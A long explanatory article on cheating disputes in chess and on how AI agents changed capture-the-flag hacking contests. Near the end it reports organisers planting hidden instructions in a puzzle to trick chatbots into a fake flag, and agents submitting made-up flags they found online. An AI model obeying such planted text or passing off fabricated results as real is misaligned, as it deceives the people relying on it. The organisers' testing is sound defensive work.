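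In October, Chess.com published a 72-page report concluding that Niemann had probably received illegal help in more than 100 online games, some in events with prize money and the latest in 2020. Chess.com found no concrete statistical evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other over-the-board game, but it described his rise as extraordinary and said some of his tournaments deserved a closer look. Chess.com had a commercial interest in the affair because it was buying Carlsen's company, Play Magnus Group, at the time.

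Kenneth Regan studied about two years of Niemann's over-the-board games and found nothing abnormal. His method can miss occasional help, so his result is mainly evidence against heavy engine use. Regan agreed that Niemann had cheated online, but FIDE's investigators, who used his analysis, put the number of games at 32 to 55, well below Chess.com's figure. The evidence therefore supported Carlsen's claim that Niemann had cheated online more than he admitted, but not the suspicion about St Louis.

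Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com, Hikaru Nakamura and others in October 2022 for at least $100 million, alleging defamation and a conspiracy to shut him out of professional chess. In June 2023 a federal judge dismissed his competition-law claims and declined to hear the rest, which he could still have brought in state court. The parties settled in August. Chess.com reopened Niemann's account, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence of cheating in their game and said he would play Niemann again. No court decided whether the accusation was true or defamatory.

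In December 2023, FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for leaving the tournament without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation.

Niemann has done well since. He won a tournament in Zagreb in November 2023 with eight points from nine games, and in September 2024 he reached the semi-finals of the Speed Chess Championship in Paris, where he lost to Carlsen. In 2025 his classical rating passed 2730, which put him around the world's top 20. Officials probably watched few players more closely in those years, so his improvement is fairly good evidence that he had not depended on an engine before. The affair still attracts attention. *Checkmate* (Mezrich, 2026) dramatises the game in St Louis, and a newspaper ran an extract in October under a headline about scandal and cheating.

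### Nakamura's 46 games

In November 2023 Nakamura won 45 of 46 three-minute games on Chess.com and drew the other. Kramnik, who had himself faced accusations during his 2006 title match, wrote on his Chess.com blog that some such results had a probability "way below one percent". According to Dot Esports, Chess.com replied that it had generated nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating.

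The first question is how unlikely the streak was for an honest player. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, took Nakamura's rating as 3300 and his opponents' average as 2933. By the Elo formula, that gap gives an expected score of 0.8916 per game, which they used as his chance of winning each one. The chance of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then

46 × 0.8916⁴⁵ × 0.1084 ≈ 0.0286, or about 1 in 35.

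Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, put the probability at 1 in 521. Chess.com had asked Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, for an independent analysis, and supplied the data but did not pay him. He estimated separate chances of winning and drawing from 293,047 games by seven top players, and found that Nakamura would be expected to score about 40.4 points in the 46 games.

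The two figures differ by a factor of 15, mainly because an Elo expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it overstates the chance of winning outright. Maharaj and colleagues also allowed for a loss in the one game that Nakamura did not win, although he drew it. Rosenthal's figure is better. It means that Kramnik was right about the streak taken alone, since 1 in 521 is about 0.2%.

But Nakamura played 57,421 games on the site between January 2014 and July 2024, enough for 1,248 separate blocks of 46 games. If each block had a 1 in 521 chance of being such a streak, he would have had about 2.4 of them on average, and a 91% chance of at least one. This estimate is rough because his opponents varied in strength and streaks can start in the middle of a block.

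Rosenthal therefore simulated Nakamura's whole record 10,000 times, using the real ratings and colours for every game and drawing new results at random. The rarest streak in the real record was 41 games long, in March 2020, and had a probability of 1 in 6,943. In 45% of the simulated records, the rarest streak was at least that unlikely. The disputed streak was only the eleventh rarest. The real record's most unusual feature was its four streaks with probabilities of 1 in 2,437 or less, and about 12% of the simulations had at least four streaks that unlikely.

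Kramnik objected to mixing games at different speeds, and to including Nakamura's own games when estimating how often strong players win. When Rosenthal used only the three-minute games, the probability of the disputed streak rose to 1 in 231. When he also left Nakamura's games out of the estimate, it rose to 1 in 192. Kramnik also asked why Carlsen had so few long streaks. Nakamura had 21 streaks with probabilities below 1 in 200 and Carlsen had one, but Carlsen had played only 5,104 games on the site. Nakamura had also faced weaker opponents, outrating them by an average of 400 points, compared with 242 for Carlsen.

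### Choosing the streak after seeing it

Maharaj and colleagues argue that Kramnik mistook the low probability of the streak for the probability that Nakamura was honest. They correct the error by accounting for how common cheating is, using former world champion Viswanathan Anand's estimate that about one player in 10,000 cheats online. They also assume that a cheater would be certain to produce such a streak, the assumption least favourable to Nakamura. Multiplying 10,000 by 0.0286, the probability of the streak if he was honest, gives odds of 286 to 1 that he was honest, or a 99.65% chance. If one player in 500 cheats, the chance is 93.5%.

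They disagree with the other usual defence, that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of thousands, because they say it violates the likelihood principle. This principle holds that the evidence in data depends only on how probable the data are under each explanation, not on the rule the researcher used to stop collecting them. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Chess Scandal Revisited II*, a post on a statistics blog, replies that the principle does not allow anyone to pick one streak from a longer series and ignore the rest. Testing a streak chosen for looking special will simply confirm that it is special.

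The table shows how much this matters by giving the chance that Nakamura was honest, calculated in three ways. All three assume that a cheat would certainly produce the evidence. The first two columns of results use only the 46 games. The last uses his whole record and is based on how often an honest player facing the same opponents would have a streak at least as unlikely as Nakamura's rarest.

| Share of online players who cheat | 46 games, 1 in 35 (Maharaj and colleagues) | 46 games, 1 in 521 (Rosenthal) | Rarest streak in the whole record, 45% |
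|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.65% | 95% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 500 | 93.5% | 49% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 50 | 58% | 9% | 96% |

The reassuring answer from Maharaj and colleagues depends on Anand's low estimate of how common cheating is. If we instead use Regan's rough figure for online chess, one player in 50, and the more accurate probability for the streak, the 46 games alone make Nakamura look almost certainly guilty. Under the same assumptions, he is still very probably innocent when his whole record is counted. Bayesian Spectacles is therefore right that singling out the streak matters, and here it matters more than which of the two streak probabilities we use.

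Rosenthal points out that someone who cheated consistently would have an inflated rating, which would make long streaks look normal. A player who cheated in every other game might have no long streaks at all. His analysis removes the reason for suspecting Nakamura, which is enough to answer Kramnik's argument.

### Navara and Naroditsky

Kramnik's campaign went far beyond Nakamura. His main target was Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz event for titled players, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he published a list of twelve top players under a heading with that nickname, and added "Enjoy". He often told readers to draw their own conclusions. FIDE's fair-play investigators said he had also targeted children as young as ten, according to FIDE's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026). Kramnik said in his defence that he had published accurate statistics and asked for investigations,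 that the nickname was a joke about the event, and that he was not responsible for how other people read his posts.

The Czech grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that the accusations had left him with panic attacks and trouble sleeping and concentrating. He lost 68 rating points, and in June 2024 he had suicidal thoughts. Kramnik says he never accused Navara of cheating, that Navara misunderstood a post, and that he quickly explained what he meant. In May 2025 Kramnik published a letter threatening Navara with legal action, and he later sued Navara, Chess.com and the news site Chessdom for defamation in Geneva.

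Daniel Naroditsky was an American grandmaster with a large following as an online teacher and commentator. Kramnik suggested that Naroditsky had run an engine on a second screen while he played. Kramnik told FIDE that Naroditsky had admitted to running the engine, and that the open question was how it could follow the game in real time. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. Friends of Naroditsky told FIDE that he had become anxious, lost weight and grown obsessed with proving his innocence.

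Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. FIDE's fair-play commission mentioned his death "without implying causation", and Kramnik denies that his statements had any part in it. His friends' accounts are evidence of how the accusations affected him while he was alive, but they do not establish why he died.

### FIDE's decision on Kramnik

In November 2025 FIDE's management board complained to the ethics commission about Kramnik's statements on Naroditsky and Navara, according to ChessBase's *FIDE opens case against former World Champion Vladimir Kramnik* (2025). The fair-play commission filed its own complaint in December, asking for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine.

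The fair-play commission also consulted experts on Kramnik's statistics, including Regan, Jeff Sonas and David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster and academic. Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks were normal. The three experts also rejected Kramnik's use of accuracy figures and performance ratings as evidence of misconduct. Kramnik refused to answer the investigators' questions because he disputed their authority. He said they had misunderstood his method, which looked for "overperforming" streaks, not just winning ones.

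The ethics chamber accepted part of this defence. It held that the experts' report could not definitively prove Kramnik's method unreliable, because he had never fully disclosed it. But it held that a reliable method would not excuse misconduct, and it judged him on how he had made his claims. It disregarded evidence it considered unreliable, and warned that posts submitted only as web links can change or disappear before an appeal.

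On 3 July 2026 FIDE announced that the chamber had found Kramnik responsible for bullying, psychological abuse, false or unjustified public accusations and failing to cooperate with the investigation, among other violations. The chamber dismissed several charges, including one that he had damaged FIDE's reputation. It banned him for two years from playing in FIDE competitions or holding official chess functions, and suspended the second year for a three-year probation period. It also ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community.

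Kramnik appealed, alleging repeated procedural violations. The Court of Arbitration for Sport scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). The court often publishes its decisions weeks or months after a hearing. Kramnik has also sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

Carlsen's much lighter penalty is defensible. He accused one adult who had admitted to cheating online, and he later acknowledged the lack of proof that his opponent had cheated in their game. Kramnik named many players over two years and continued after experts told him that the figures did not show what he implied.

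### What suspicion does to a contest

Doubts can persist after a clean test result. Regan's analysis did not end the suspicion of Niemann, and nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura did not satisfy Kramnik. Making an accusation takes much less work than answering one. Kramnik made his with a blog post and a table. To answer it, Rosenthal analyzed almost 300,000 games and then revised the work at length to deal with Kramnik's objections.

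Suspicion can also change results when nobody cheats. Navara says he lost rating points because of it. Carlsen resigned after one move against Niemann, giving him a free win in a tournament where the other players had to earn theirs. A player who thinks the opponent is using an engine may play worse, and then treat the loss as further evidence of cheating.

One argument for public accusations is that organisers act faster when famous players embarrass them. In St Louis, the organisers introduced a broadcast delay and extra checks almost immediately after Carlsen withdrew, which supports this. Carlsen said he had considered withdrawing before the tournament, when he learned that Niemann would be playing, but a private complaint at that stage might have achieved less.

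Kramnik can make a similar claim. In July 2024, after months of his attacks on Titled Tuesday, Chess.com published an estimate of how many of its players cheated. He told FIDE that both it and Chess.com had repeatedly ignored his requests to examine his findings. He also said that Chess.com's contracts kept many professionals quiet, and that other top players, including Fabiano Caruana, shared his doubts about the event. Even Rosenthal thanked him for raising some legitimate issues that improved the analysis.

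The evidence that pressure from Carlsen and Kramnik worked is mostly timing, and it is stronger for Carlsen. FIDE had been tightening its rules since at least 2014, and Chess.com had its own commercial reasons to protect its prize events. Organisers adopted measures such as delays, searches and cameras, which apply to everyone, so a champion could have demanded them without casting suspicion on a particular player.

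Punishing accusers may also silence players who have good reasons for suspicion. The risk is smaller in a tournament hall, where an arbiter can act on a private complaint the same day. Kirill Shevchenko's opponents noticed his absences from the board, and officials found the phone. Online, officials usually can't search for a phone, and the complainant has to trust a company that keeps its methods and most of its evidence secret. Chess.com could let independent statisticians audit a random sample of its decisions, including those that cleared well-known players, and publish the error rate. Kramnik might not accept the result, but other players would have better evidence than his lists or the company's assurances.

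## What AI agents did to capture-the-flag contests

Hacking contests keep no record like the moves of a chess game. Their results show that teams are solving more challenges sooner, but not how they do it. Most of the evidence about AI in these contests is therefore indirect, but it is still fairly strong, because some results that had been stable for years changed within a few months.

### From the easy challenges to nearly all of them

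In the first half of 2025 the AI company Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven security contests. In March Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for school students, and solved 32 of its 41 challenges. In April it solved no challenges at Plaid CTF or in the DEF CON qualifier, which are among the hardest online contests, though about 70% of the teams at Plaid CTF also solved none. At a contest for technology companies in June, it solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and only two more over the next two days. An agent could solve easy challenges very quickly, but good human teams still did better on the hard ones.

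*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid et al., 2026) describes a jump in AI ability that players noticed in January and February 2026. Early chatbots could not take apart a compiled program, operate a debugger or recover from a wrong first guess. An agent can do all three because it runs a tool, reads the output and tries again. By early 2026, some models could also take in a whole challenge and a long record of tool output at once.

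AI agents did well in two strong contests that season. In the DiceCTF qualifier, they solved all the binary exploitation challenges, in which players attack a compiled program, except a Linux kernel problem. One player who rated the event on CTFtime (2026) wrote that AI could solve all but three of its challenges. At Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved a file of about eight gigabytes that organisers had to hand out physically, a video game on a real console, and tricking the organisers in person.

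Making challenges harder for people doesn't necessarily make them harder for agents. Browser exploitation is among the hardest things human players attempt, but researchers have published so much about it that models are unexpectedly good at it. According to Macaulay and colleagues, the challenges that still resisted agents in mid-2026 mostly lacked a published precedent. Examples were cryptography built on unusual mathematics and web applications with flaws that depend on exact timing. Such challenges lose this protection once somebody publishes a solution.

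Their list comes from their own play and published tests, and it has probably shrunk since. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network.

Agents had done less well at defending a network against live attackers. In the 2026 American collegiate cyber-defence competition, a team of up to 32 Anthropic agents finished seventh of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). The other ten teams each had eight students.

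### A fifty-way tie at picoCTF

The largest set of results comes from picoCTF. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared its contests from 2021 to 2026. They work for CyLab, the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs picoCTF, so they had complete records of who solved what and when. They looked most closely at teams ranked 6 to 50, which are strong but not the very best, and at challenges the organisers had classed as hard.

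| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams finishing within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026 the top 50 teams solved every challenge and tied, so finishing time alone decided their order. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell to 5 minutes, from about 40 in 2024 and 2025. A few heavily automated teams could have caused that fall, since the figure depends only on the fastest team for each challenge. But the whole field's solve rate on hard challenges also rose above 18%, from between 5% and 7% in earlier years. Nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20% to 26% in most earlier years.

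Kearns and colleagues could not see which tools players used, so they had to rule out other causes. Leaked answers usually lead to a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but in 2026 the fast solves began as soon as the contest opened. They also say the hard challenges were no easier than before. This is the organisers' own judgement, but the contest has run for ten days instead of fourteen since 2025, which should have made a full score harder to reach. An influx of talented players is also possible, but it would have had to be enormous, because the share of American school teams that solved a hard challenge rose from about one in five to half in a single year.

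The paper's most worrying finding is that returning players became less likely to improve. Of 800 people whose second contest came before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with only 41% of the 3,824 whose second contest came after 2023.

This is weak evidence that AI stops people learning. A percentile rank compares players with everyone else, so people can get much better and still drop if the rest improve more. The earlier group also contains only players who returned in 2022, when the contest had an expanded track for beginners. If that track attracted many weaker players, it would have raised the rank of almost anyone who returned that year. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge the later group is probably more mixed, but they doubt that a stronger field alone explains a gap of 43 percentage points.

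CyLab reports 2,978 teams for 2026, and Anthropic reports 10,460 for 2025. The two figures probably count different things, so they are poor evidence that seven teams in ten disappeared. Anthropic's figure is the number of teams on the scoreboard, 6,533 of which solved at least one challenge. CyLab also reports 14,286 participants for 2026, which would mean almost five people per team. Its records for the 2019 platform show 27,151 people in 12,542 teams, or about two per team.

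The 2026 figure may therefore leave out people who entered alone. If the average team size stayed the same, about 7,800 people entered alone and the scoreboard had roughly 10,800 entries, slightly more than in 2025. This is a guess, but it shows that the two published figures are not evidence of a decline.

### Hack The Box's machines and contests

*The Death of the CTF*, the white paper that recommends a separate AI-assisted track, analyses a longer series of results, the first-solve times for 423 practice machines that Hack The Box released between March 2017 and October 2025. The time until someone first gained full control of a machine fell by about 16% a year. The trend explains only 12% of the variation in times between machines, which differ greatly in difficulty.

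The author compares machines released before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and argues that AI is the best explanation for the shorter times in the later period. The median time fell by 47% for easy machines, 32% for medium, 27% for hard and 67% for the hardest, though the later period had only 15 of the hardest. These figures don't show that times began falling faster in 2022. The midpoints of the two periods are a little over four years apart, and a steady fall of 16% a year would cut times by about half in that period. Better tools, more players and more published solutions may already have been shortening the times.

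The white paper also acknowledges that it has no direct information on who used AI. The data cover only the fastest player on each machine, and they stop shortly before the jump that players noticed in early 2026. They are good evidence that top players got faster over eight years, but not of how much AI contributed.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* directly compares teams with and without AI at the company's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025. AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams the ratio was only 1.69, although the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times as fast. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

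The contest did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the teams that used it may have differed from the others. A human-only field probably includes many casual entrants who solve one or two challenges and leave, which would inflate the 3.2 figure. The comparison among the top 5% is fairer because those teams were all trying hard. Hack The Box's conclusion that AI makes skilled people more valuable also suits its business of training them and testing AI agents.

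In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for companies' security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent. Across the contest, 54 teams registered 93 agent accounts, but only 46 of the accounts were active, and they submitted 4.2% of the flags. These figures are a minimum, because they would miss an agent whose owner submitted its flags from an ordinary account.

Fifteen teams solved every challenge in 2026, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26.1 hours in 2024. Most of that drop happened by 2025, when the median was 16.3 hours, so the agents of 2026 can't be the main cause. Hack The Box also changed the challenges from year to year, and it acknowledges that it can't separate the causes using its data.

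### Players with an assistant, and agents without players

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied people's AI use directly instead of inferring it from contest results. They ran a 24-hour contest on a university campus, with 17 new challenges worth a total of 7,700 points. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study and were given a chat assistant that recorded their messages. The researchers also ran four agent systems on the same challenges, each with three Claude models.

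The best agent scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95 in fees. The players could use the same Claude models, so the difference in scores came mostly from how people used them.

Before the contest, most players said they preferred to understand a command before running it. But they usually ran whatever the assistant suggested and pasted back the output, typically within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. An expert who reviewed some of the logs thought these players were little more than an interface between the model and the computer. An agent runs its own commands, so it doesn't need a person in that role.

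The best players pointed the assistant towards a workable approach by telling it what they suspected and which results mattered. Many beginners pasted in the whole challenge and asked for the answer, and some did this repeatedly in the hope of a better result. The researchers call this "answer shopping". Answer shopping succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' attempts overall.

Experience with AI partly made up for a lack of hacking knowledge. Among players who reported little hacking expertise but a lot of practice with AI, 64% reached middling or high scores. Among those with neither, 85% solved one challenge or none. These groups were small, the players rated their own experience, and the study covered a single contest with models from 2025.

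### The DEF CON contests

In a live head-to-head challenge at the 2025 DEF CON contest, a player learned from a judge that they had already won, because their agent had finished without their noticing. DEF CON's *Call for Hosts* describes this as an exciting novelty that was expected to be normal in 2026.

The 2026 DEF CON qualifier had new organisers, the Benevolent Bureau of Birds. According to Macaulay and colleagues, they allowed teams to use AI, but not to solve a challenge outright, and gave them categories for declaring how much they had used. Many people still took part. One joint Brazilian team had about 73 participants from many clubs and universities, according to *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) by CloudLabs UFSCar, one of those clubs.

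The finals are much harder. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), written by a security tester who plays in these contests, reports that teams at the August 2025 final solved two challenges with major help from language models, but that the models weren't particularly useful for the rest. It also says that agents still could not solve most challenges at the hardest events by themselves. It is unclear how far this was still true at the August 2026 final, because models improved quickly in the meantime.

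### What a place on the scoreboard now shows

The same author played alone at BSidesSF, an easier contest in San Francisco, and came fifth in 2025. The author estimated that playing without AI in 2026 would have meant about 75th place. Agents on a $100-a-month plan could solve almost every challenge from a one-line instruction, but that was far from enough for the top ten, all of whom had automated the whole process.

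The 2026 results show a tie like the one at picoCTF. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that 16 of the 688 teams reached the maximum score, so speed decided the winner. The winning team ran several models on each challenge at once, while another program passed useful discoveries between them.

In the jeopardy format, a challenge separates two teams only if one of them fails to solve it. Once nearly every team has an agent that can solve a challenge, that challenge adds the same few points to everybody's score. When agents can solve every challenge, only speed separates the teams, and that depends on how many agents a team runs, how good they are and how quickly it starts them. Correspondence chess reached a similar limit when nearly every game became a draw.

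This supports Kabir's complaint that the contests have become pay-to-win. Macaulay and colleagues mention a report that one team spent about $8,000 on AI use during a single European contest in October 2025. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, makes the same complaint on behalf of OtterSec, a security company that sponsors contests. Teams never had equal resources, since some had dozens of members and others had one, but the larger teams' advantage at least came from human hackers.

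At the hardest events, the scoreboard still partly reflects human skill, because the few challenges that agents can't solve are worth the most points and decide who wins. Lower down, a good position no longer shows that the team's members could have solved the challenges themselves.

### Players, authors and events

Macaulay and colleagues interviewed three experienced people about AI in capture-the-flag contests. One plays cryptography challenges at national-team level. He said he used to feel he had a real chance, but now every challenge seems to have dozens of solves already, which he finds very demotivating. Another still competes, mostly to qualify for finals, and uses AI heavily. He had planned to take up cryptography but decided against it when he found that the model could do it all. The third, who designs challenges, said that senior players had told organisers they would not compete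 unless AI was banned. Three volunteers can't represent all players, and one of them had seen an outline of the study's argument beforehand.

On kabir.au, Kabir reports that his former team, TheHackersCrew, and many other well-known teams have stopped playing, play with far fewer people or struggle to reach the top ten. He gives no figures. Teams that struggle to reach the top ten may not have withdrawn, but fallen behind rivals that automated faster. Counting how many events the 50 best teams of 2024 entered in 2026, using CTFtime's records, could help to distinguish withdrawal from falling behind.

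Challenge authors have their own reasons to stop. Debono describes spending months on a challenge, only for a model released the day before the contest to solve it at the first attempt. Authors also used to learn from watching people struggle with their challenges, which they can't do if nobody tries them by hand. *The no-LLM policy*, from the Swiss contest LakeCTF, makes a similar complaint. OtterSec has become much more selective about sponsoring jeopardy contests and has set aside $100,000 for formats in which the scoreboard is still meaningful. A sponsor's spending decisions are firmer evidence than a complaint, though these show only what one company did.

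However, 80% of players who gave feedback on the Ph0wn contest saw no issue with using AI, though challenge authors were more reluctant, according to *CTFs and AI*. On every challenge, some teams said AI had helped and others said it had not. The 80% probably overstates how content hackers are in general, because players who had already quit would not have filled in the form.

Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) report in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* that their contests, which are built around language models, grew substantially between 2023 and 2025. Some people may be leaving the old contests while others join the new ones.

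Kabir also writes that Plaid CTF, one of the best-known contests, is no longer running. It did run in April 2025, when CTFtime listed it and Anthropic entered it. Its hosts, Carnegie Mellon's team Plaid Parliament of Pwning, later won that year's DEF CON final, their fourth title in a row, according to the university.

In March 2026, the University of British Columbia announced that students and alumni from UBC and Carnegie Mellon would design the next DEF CON contest (UBC, 2026). If some of them also organise Plaid CTF, they had an ordinary reason to skip a year. Kabir gives no source for his claim and does not say why Plaid CTF stopped. Even if he is right about 2026, one missed edition doesn't show that AI ended the contest.

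### What is missing on beginners

Kabir predicts that beginners will turn to AI before they have built the instincts it replaces, because a scoreboard full of agents gives them no visible reward for effort. The measurements so far can't test this. The picoCTF results show that newcomers submit far more correct flags than they used to, but they don't show what newcomers could do without help.

Some newcomers clearly didn't understand what their agents were doing. Several picoCTF players told CyLab that their agents had found made-up flags on other websites and submitted them unchecked. Some were contesting their disqualification, saying they had not meant to cheat. Macaulay and colleagues interviewed a player who had helped at an event for younger people, where the organisers provided a weakened model that could explain ideas but not solve challenges. Many teams tried to get answers out of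 it, failed, and lost interest instead of attempting the challenge themselves.

AI can also keep a beginner going. One player at a 2026 contest had to write attack code using only printable characters, a problem they had never seen. An AI assistant named the technique without supplying the flag, and the player said this helped them understand the problem better. In Tang's study, a player with no experience kept asking the assistant questions, used the answers in later challenges and finished with the second-highest score among the complete beginners. But these are only two cases, and nobody tested whether either player could solve a similar problem alone a month later.

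A better study would randomly give some first-time players an assistant and others none, then test them all months later in a supervised room without AI. It would also count how many in each group were still playing, since beginners who quit stop learning. Xi and colleagues write that educators still lack tested designs for contests that allow AI. Chess researchers could estimate how much people learned from early chess computers because tournament players had to play without them, but online hacking contests provide no such unaided results.

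## Whether chess's answer works for hacking and programming contests

Chess organisers ban engines during games, supervise the most important games in person, and let players use engines the rest of the time. In 2026 several organisers of hacking contests tried versions of this approach, while others adopted rules closer to the open-tools view. Programming contests are a second test, because they keep better records and their organisers have been rewriting their AI rules since 2024.

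### What hacking organisers tried in 2026

| Contest | Rule on AI | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| RITSEC CTF | No AI solving, though players could ask a chatbot general questions | Organisers checked the leading teams |
| BYUCTF | No AI help with challenges | Organisers checked the leading teams |
| LakeCTF | No generative AI, except for translation | Trust, plus an in-person final |
| KalmarCTF | Teams could use AI, or declare low use and join a second scoreboard | Trust |
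| UMass CTF | Teams could use AI in the main division, but not autonomous agents in the "Old Fashioned" one | Trust |
| NorthSec | Players could use AI but had to say so | Self-reporting |

RITSEC, a student club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, enforced its ban most strictly. The person in charge of the challenges described the method on sylvie.fyi (2026). The organisers reviewed the top 15 to 20 teams every few hours and roughly the top 50 after the contest. They looked for implausibly fast solves, asked teams they suspected to explain their solutions, and watched for made-up flags, which language models tend to produce when they are stuck. Most disqualifications were for made-up flags, and none were for speed alone.

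The organisers disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams. About 20 appealed, and one succeeded. That team, WombatWarfare, came fourth in the final standings on CTFtime (2026), so letting its disqualification stand would have changed the top four. If every innocent team had appealed, about 1% of the disqualifications would have been wrong, but some probably didn't. The organisers also heard appeals against their own decisions, while in chess one FIDE commission investigates and another decides.

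The disqualifications did produce a scoreboard that separated teams. The top two tied on 6,472 points and the team in 50th place had 2,174, whereas at picoCTF the top 50 all tied. But the organisers had also removed many of the strongest entrants. Of the top 50 teams in CTFtime's yearly ranking, 36 entered, and the organisers disqualified 28 of them. Further down the scoreboard, where nobody was checking, four of the remaining teams have names beginning with "codex", the name of OpenAI's coding agent. The names don't prove that these teams used it, but the organisers also thought that checking the whole field would have led to many more disqualifications.

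Some teams had broken the rule without knowing it existed, and in others one member had used AI and lied to their teammates. The challenge lead believes that employees of two AI companies, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Z.ai, ran two of the disqualified teams. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised new safeguards.

Players disagreed about the policy. On CTFtime, where players vote on how much an event should count in the yearly ranking, RITSEC got 54.11 of a possible 72.96. Most commenters voted close to the maximum or close to 1. Critics called the rules vague and the bans arbitrary, and accused the organisers of voting for their own event.

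According to camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), the Brigham Young University students who run BYUCTF had to remove 65 of the first 75 teams, or 87%, to get ten clean ones. The writer, one of the organisers, had expected five to seven bans in the top 25. The 65 bans don't measure how many teams cheated with AI, because most teams lost their place over a single member, and the most common offence the organisers detected was registering a second team to get around the limit on guesses. They often found AI use hard to prove.

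If these figures are even roughly right, rule-breaking among leading hacking teams is far more common than Regan's estimate of one player in 50 for online chess, and organisers can rely on much weaker evidence. Suppose some warning sign is ten times as common among cheats as among honest entrants. A team showing the sign has a 97% chance of being guilty if three-quarters of the leading teams cheat, but only a 17% chance if one in 50 does. The estimate of three-quarters comes from the organisers' own decisions, so this calculation can't prove those decisions right. If the ban worked and fewer teams cheated, a larger share of the teams showing the sign would be innocent.

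### Trust and separate scoreboards

The organisers of LakeCTF, at the Swiss university EPFL, banned AI but said of enforcing the ban, "We won't." They pointed out that older rules, such as the one against sharing flags, had always depended on trust, and that a determined player could run a model on their own computer. They rejected partial limits, such as allowing only free models, because free models might improve and a total ban is easier to understand and leaves less to argue about.

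Ten teams with 80 players competed in the eight-hour final in Lausanne, according to EPFL (2026). One of the roughly 20 challenges was to fish a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with a piece of string. The winners scored 1,843 points, the runners-up 1,829 and the last team 657. Several players said the ban on AI had made the contest more fun. The host university collected these comments from people who had chosen to enter a contest without AI, so they are weak evidence of what the many players who prefer to use it think.

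The organisers of KalmarCTF and UMassCTF relied on trust too, but gave teams little reason to lie. KalmarCTF offered no prizes on its second scoreboard. UMassCTF's *“Old Fashioned” Division* (2026) set the same challenges as the main division, but only the main division awarded prizes and CTFtime points. A team could submit its flags in both divisions if it solved the challenges without autonomous agents. Players in the old-fashioned division could still use a chatbot to learn or to fix their code. The organisers rejected monitoring software as too invasive.

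KalmarCTF's weight on CTFtime (2026) was 74.00 of a possible 74.955, and three commenters praised the separate scoreboard. Most commenters praised the challenges, so the AI policy can explain only part of the difference from RITSEC. The arrangement is nearly the reverse of chess, where the human-only events have the money and the titles. An honour-based scoreboard can give people an enjoyable weekend, but organisers could not safely use it to choose finalists, because people would again gain from lying.

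At NorthSec, a Canadian contest held in May, players declared when AI had helped them, and agents could submit flags through a separate channel. *Chain of Thought F***s everybody* (Apvrille and Cauquil, 2026) classes this as a non-restrictive measure. It resembles the "Solved with AI" switch that *The Death of the CTF* recommends. Apvrille, who organises the Ph0wn contest, notes in *CTFs and AI* that players don't have to tell the truth, and that it is unclear what to report when AI helped only a little. Organisers could still use the declarations to learn which challenges AI solves, as long as players have nothing to gain by hiding its help.

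In December 2025 Apvrille and Cauquil also tried to mislead AI by adding hidden instructions to a beginners' puzzle, and most of the chatbots they tested gave a fake flag. They expected the trick to stop working before their contest in March, so they dropped it. When they tested it again in the spring, a chatbot working alone was still misled, but an agent with extra tools found the real flag in 20 minutes, and the same agent with a newer model found it in four. An organiser who depends on such traps would have to invent new ones for every contest.

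### A record of moves against a bare flag

Regan can test a player's moves, but a hacking organiser normally has only the flag and the time of submission. The time alone is weak evidence. Suppose honest teams take a median of 30 minutes to solve a puzzle, and the natural logarithm of their times follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7, so about two-thirds take between 15 minutes and an hour. A team that finishes in five minutes has a z-score of ln(30/5)/0.7, or 2.56. About one honest team in 190 would be that fast, so if 100 honest teams solve the puzzle, there is a 41% chance that at least one finishes in five minutes or less. RITSEC's organisers were therefore right to treat speed only as a reason to look closer.

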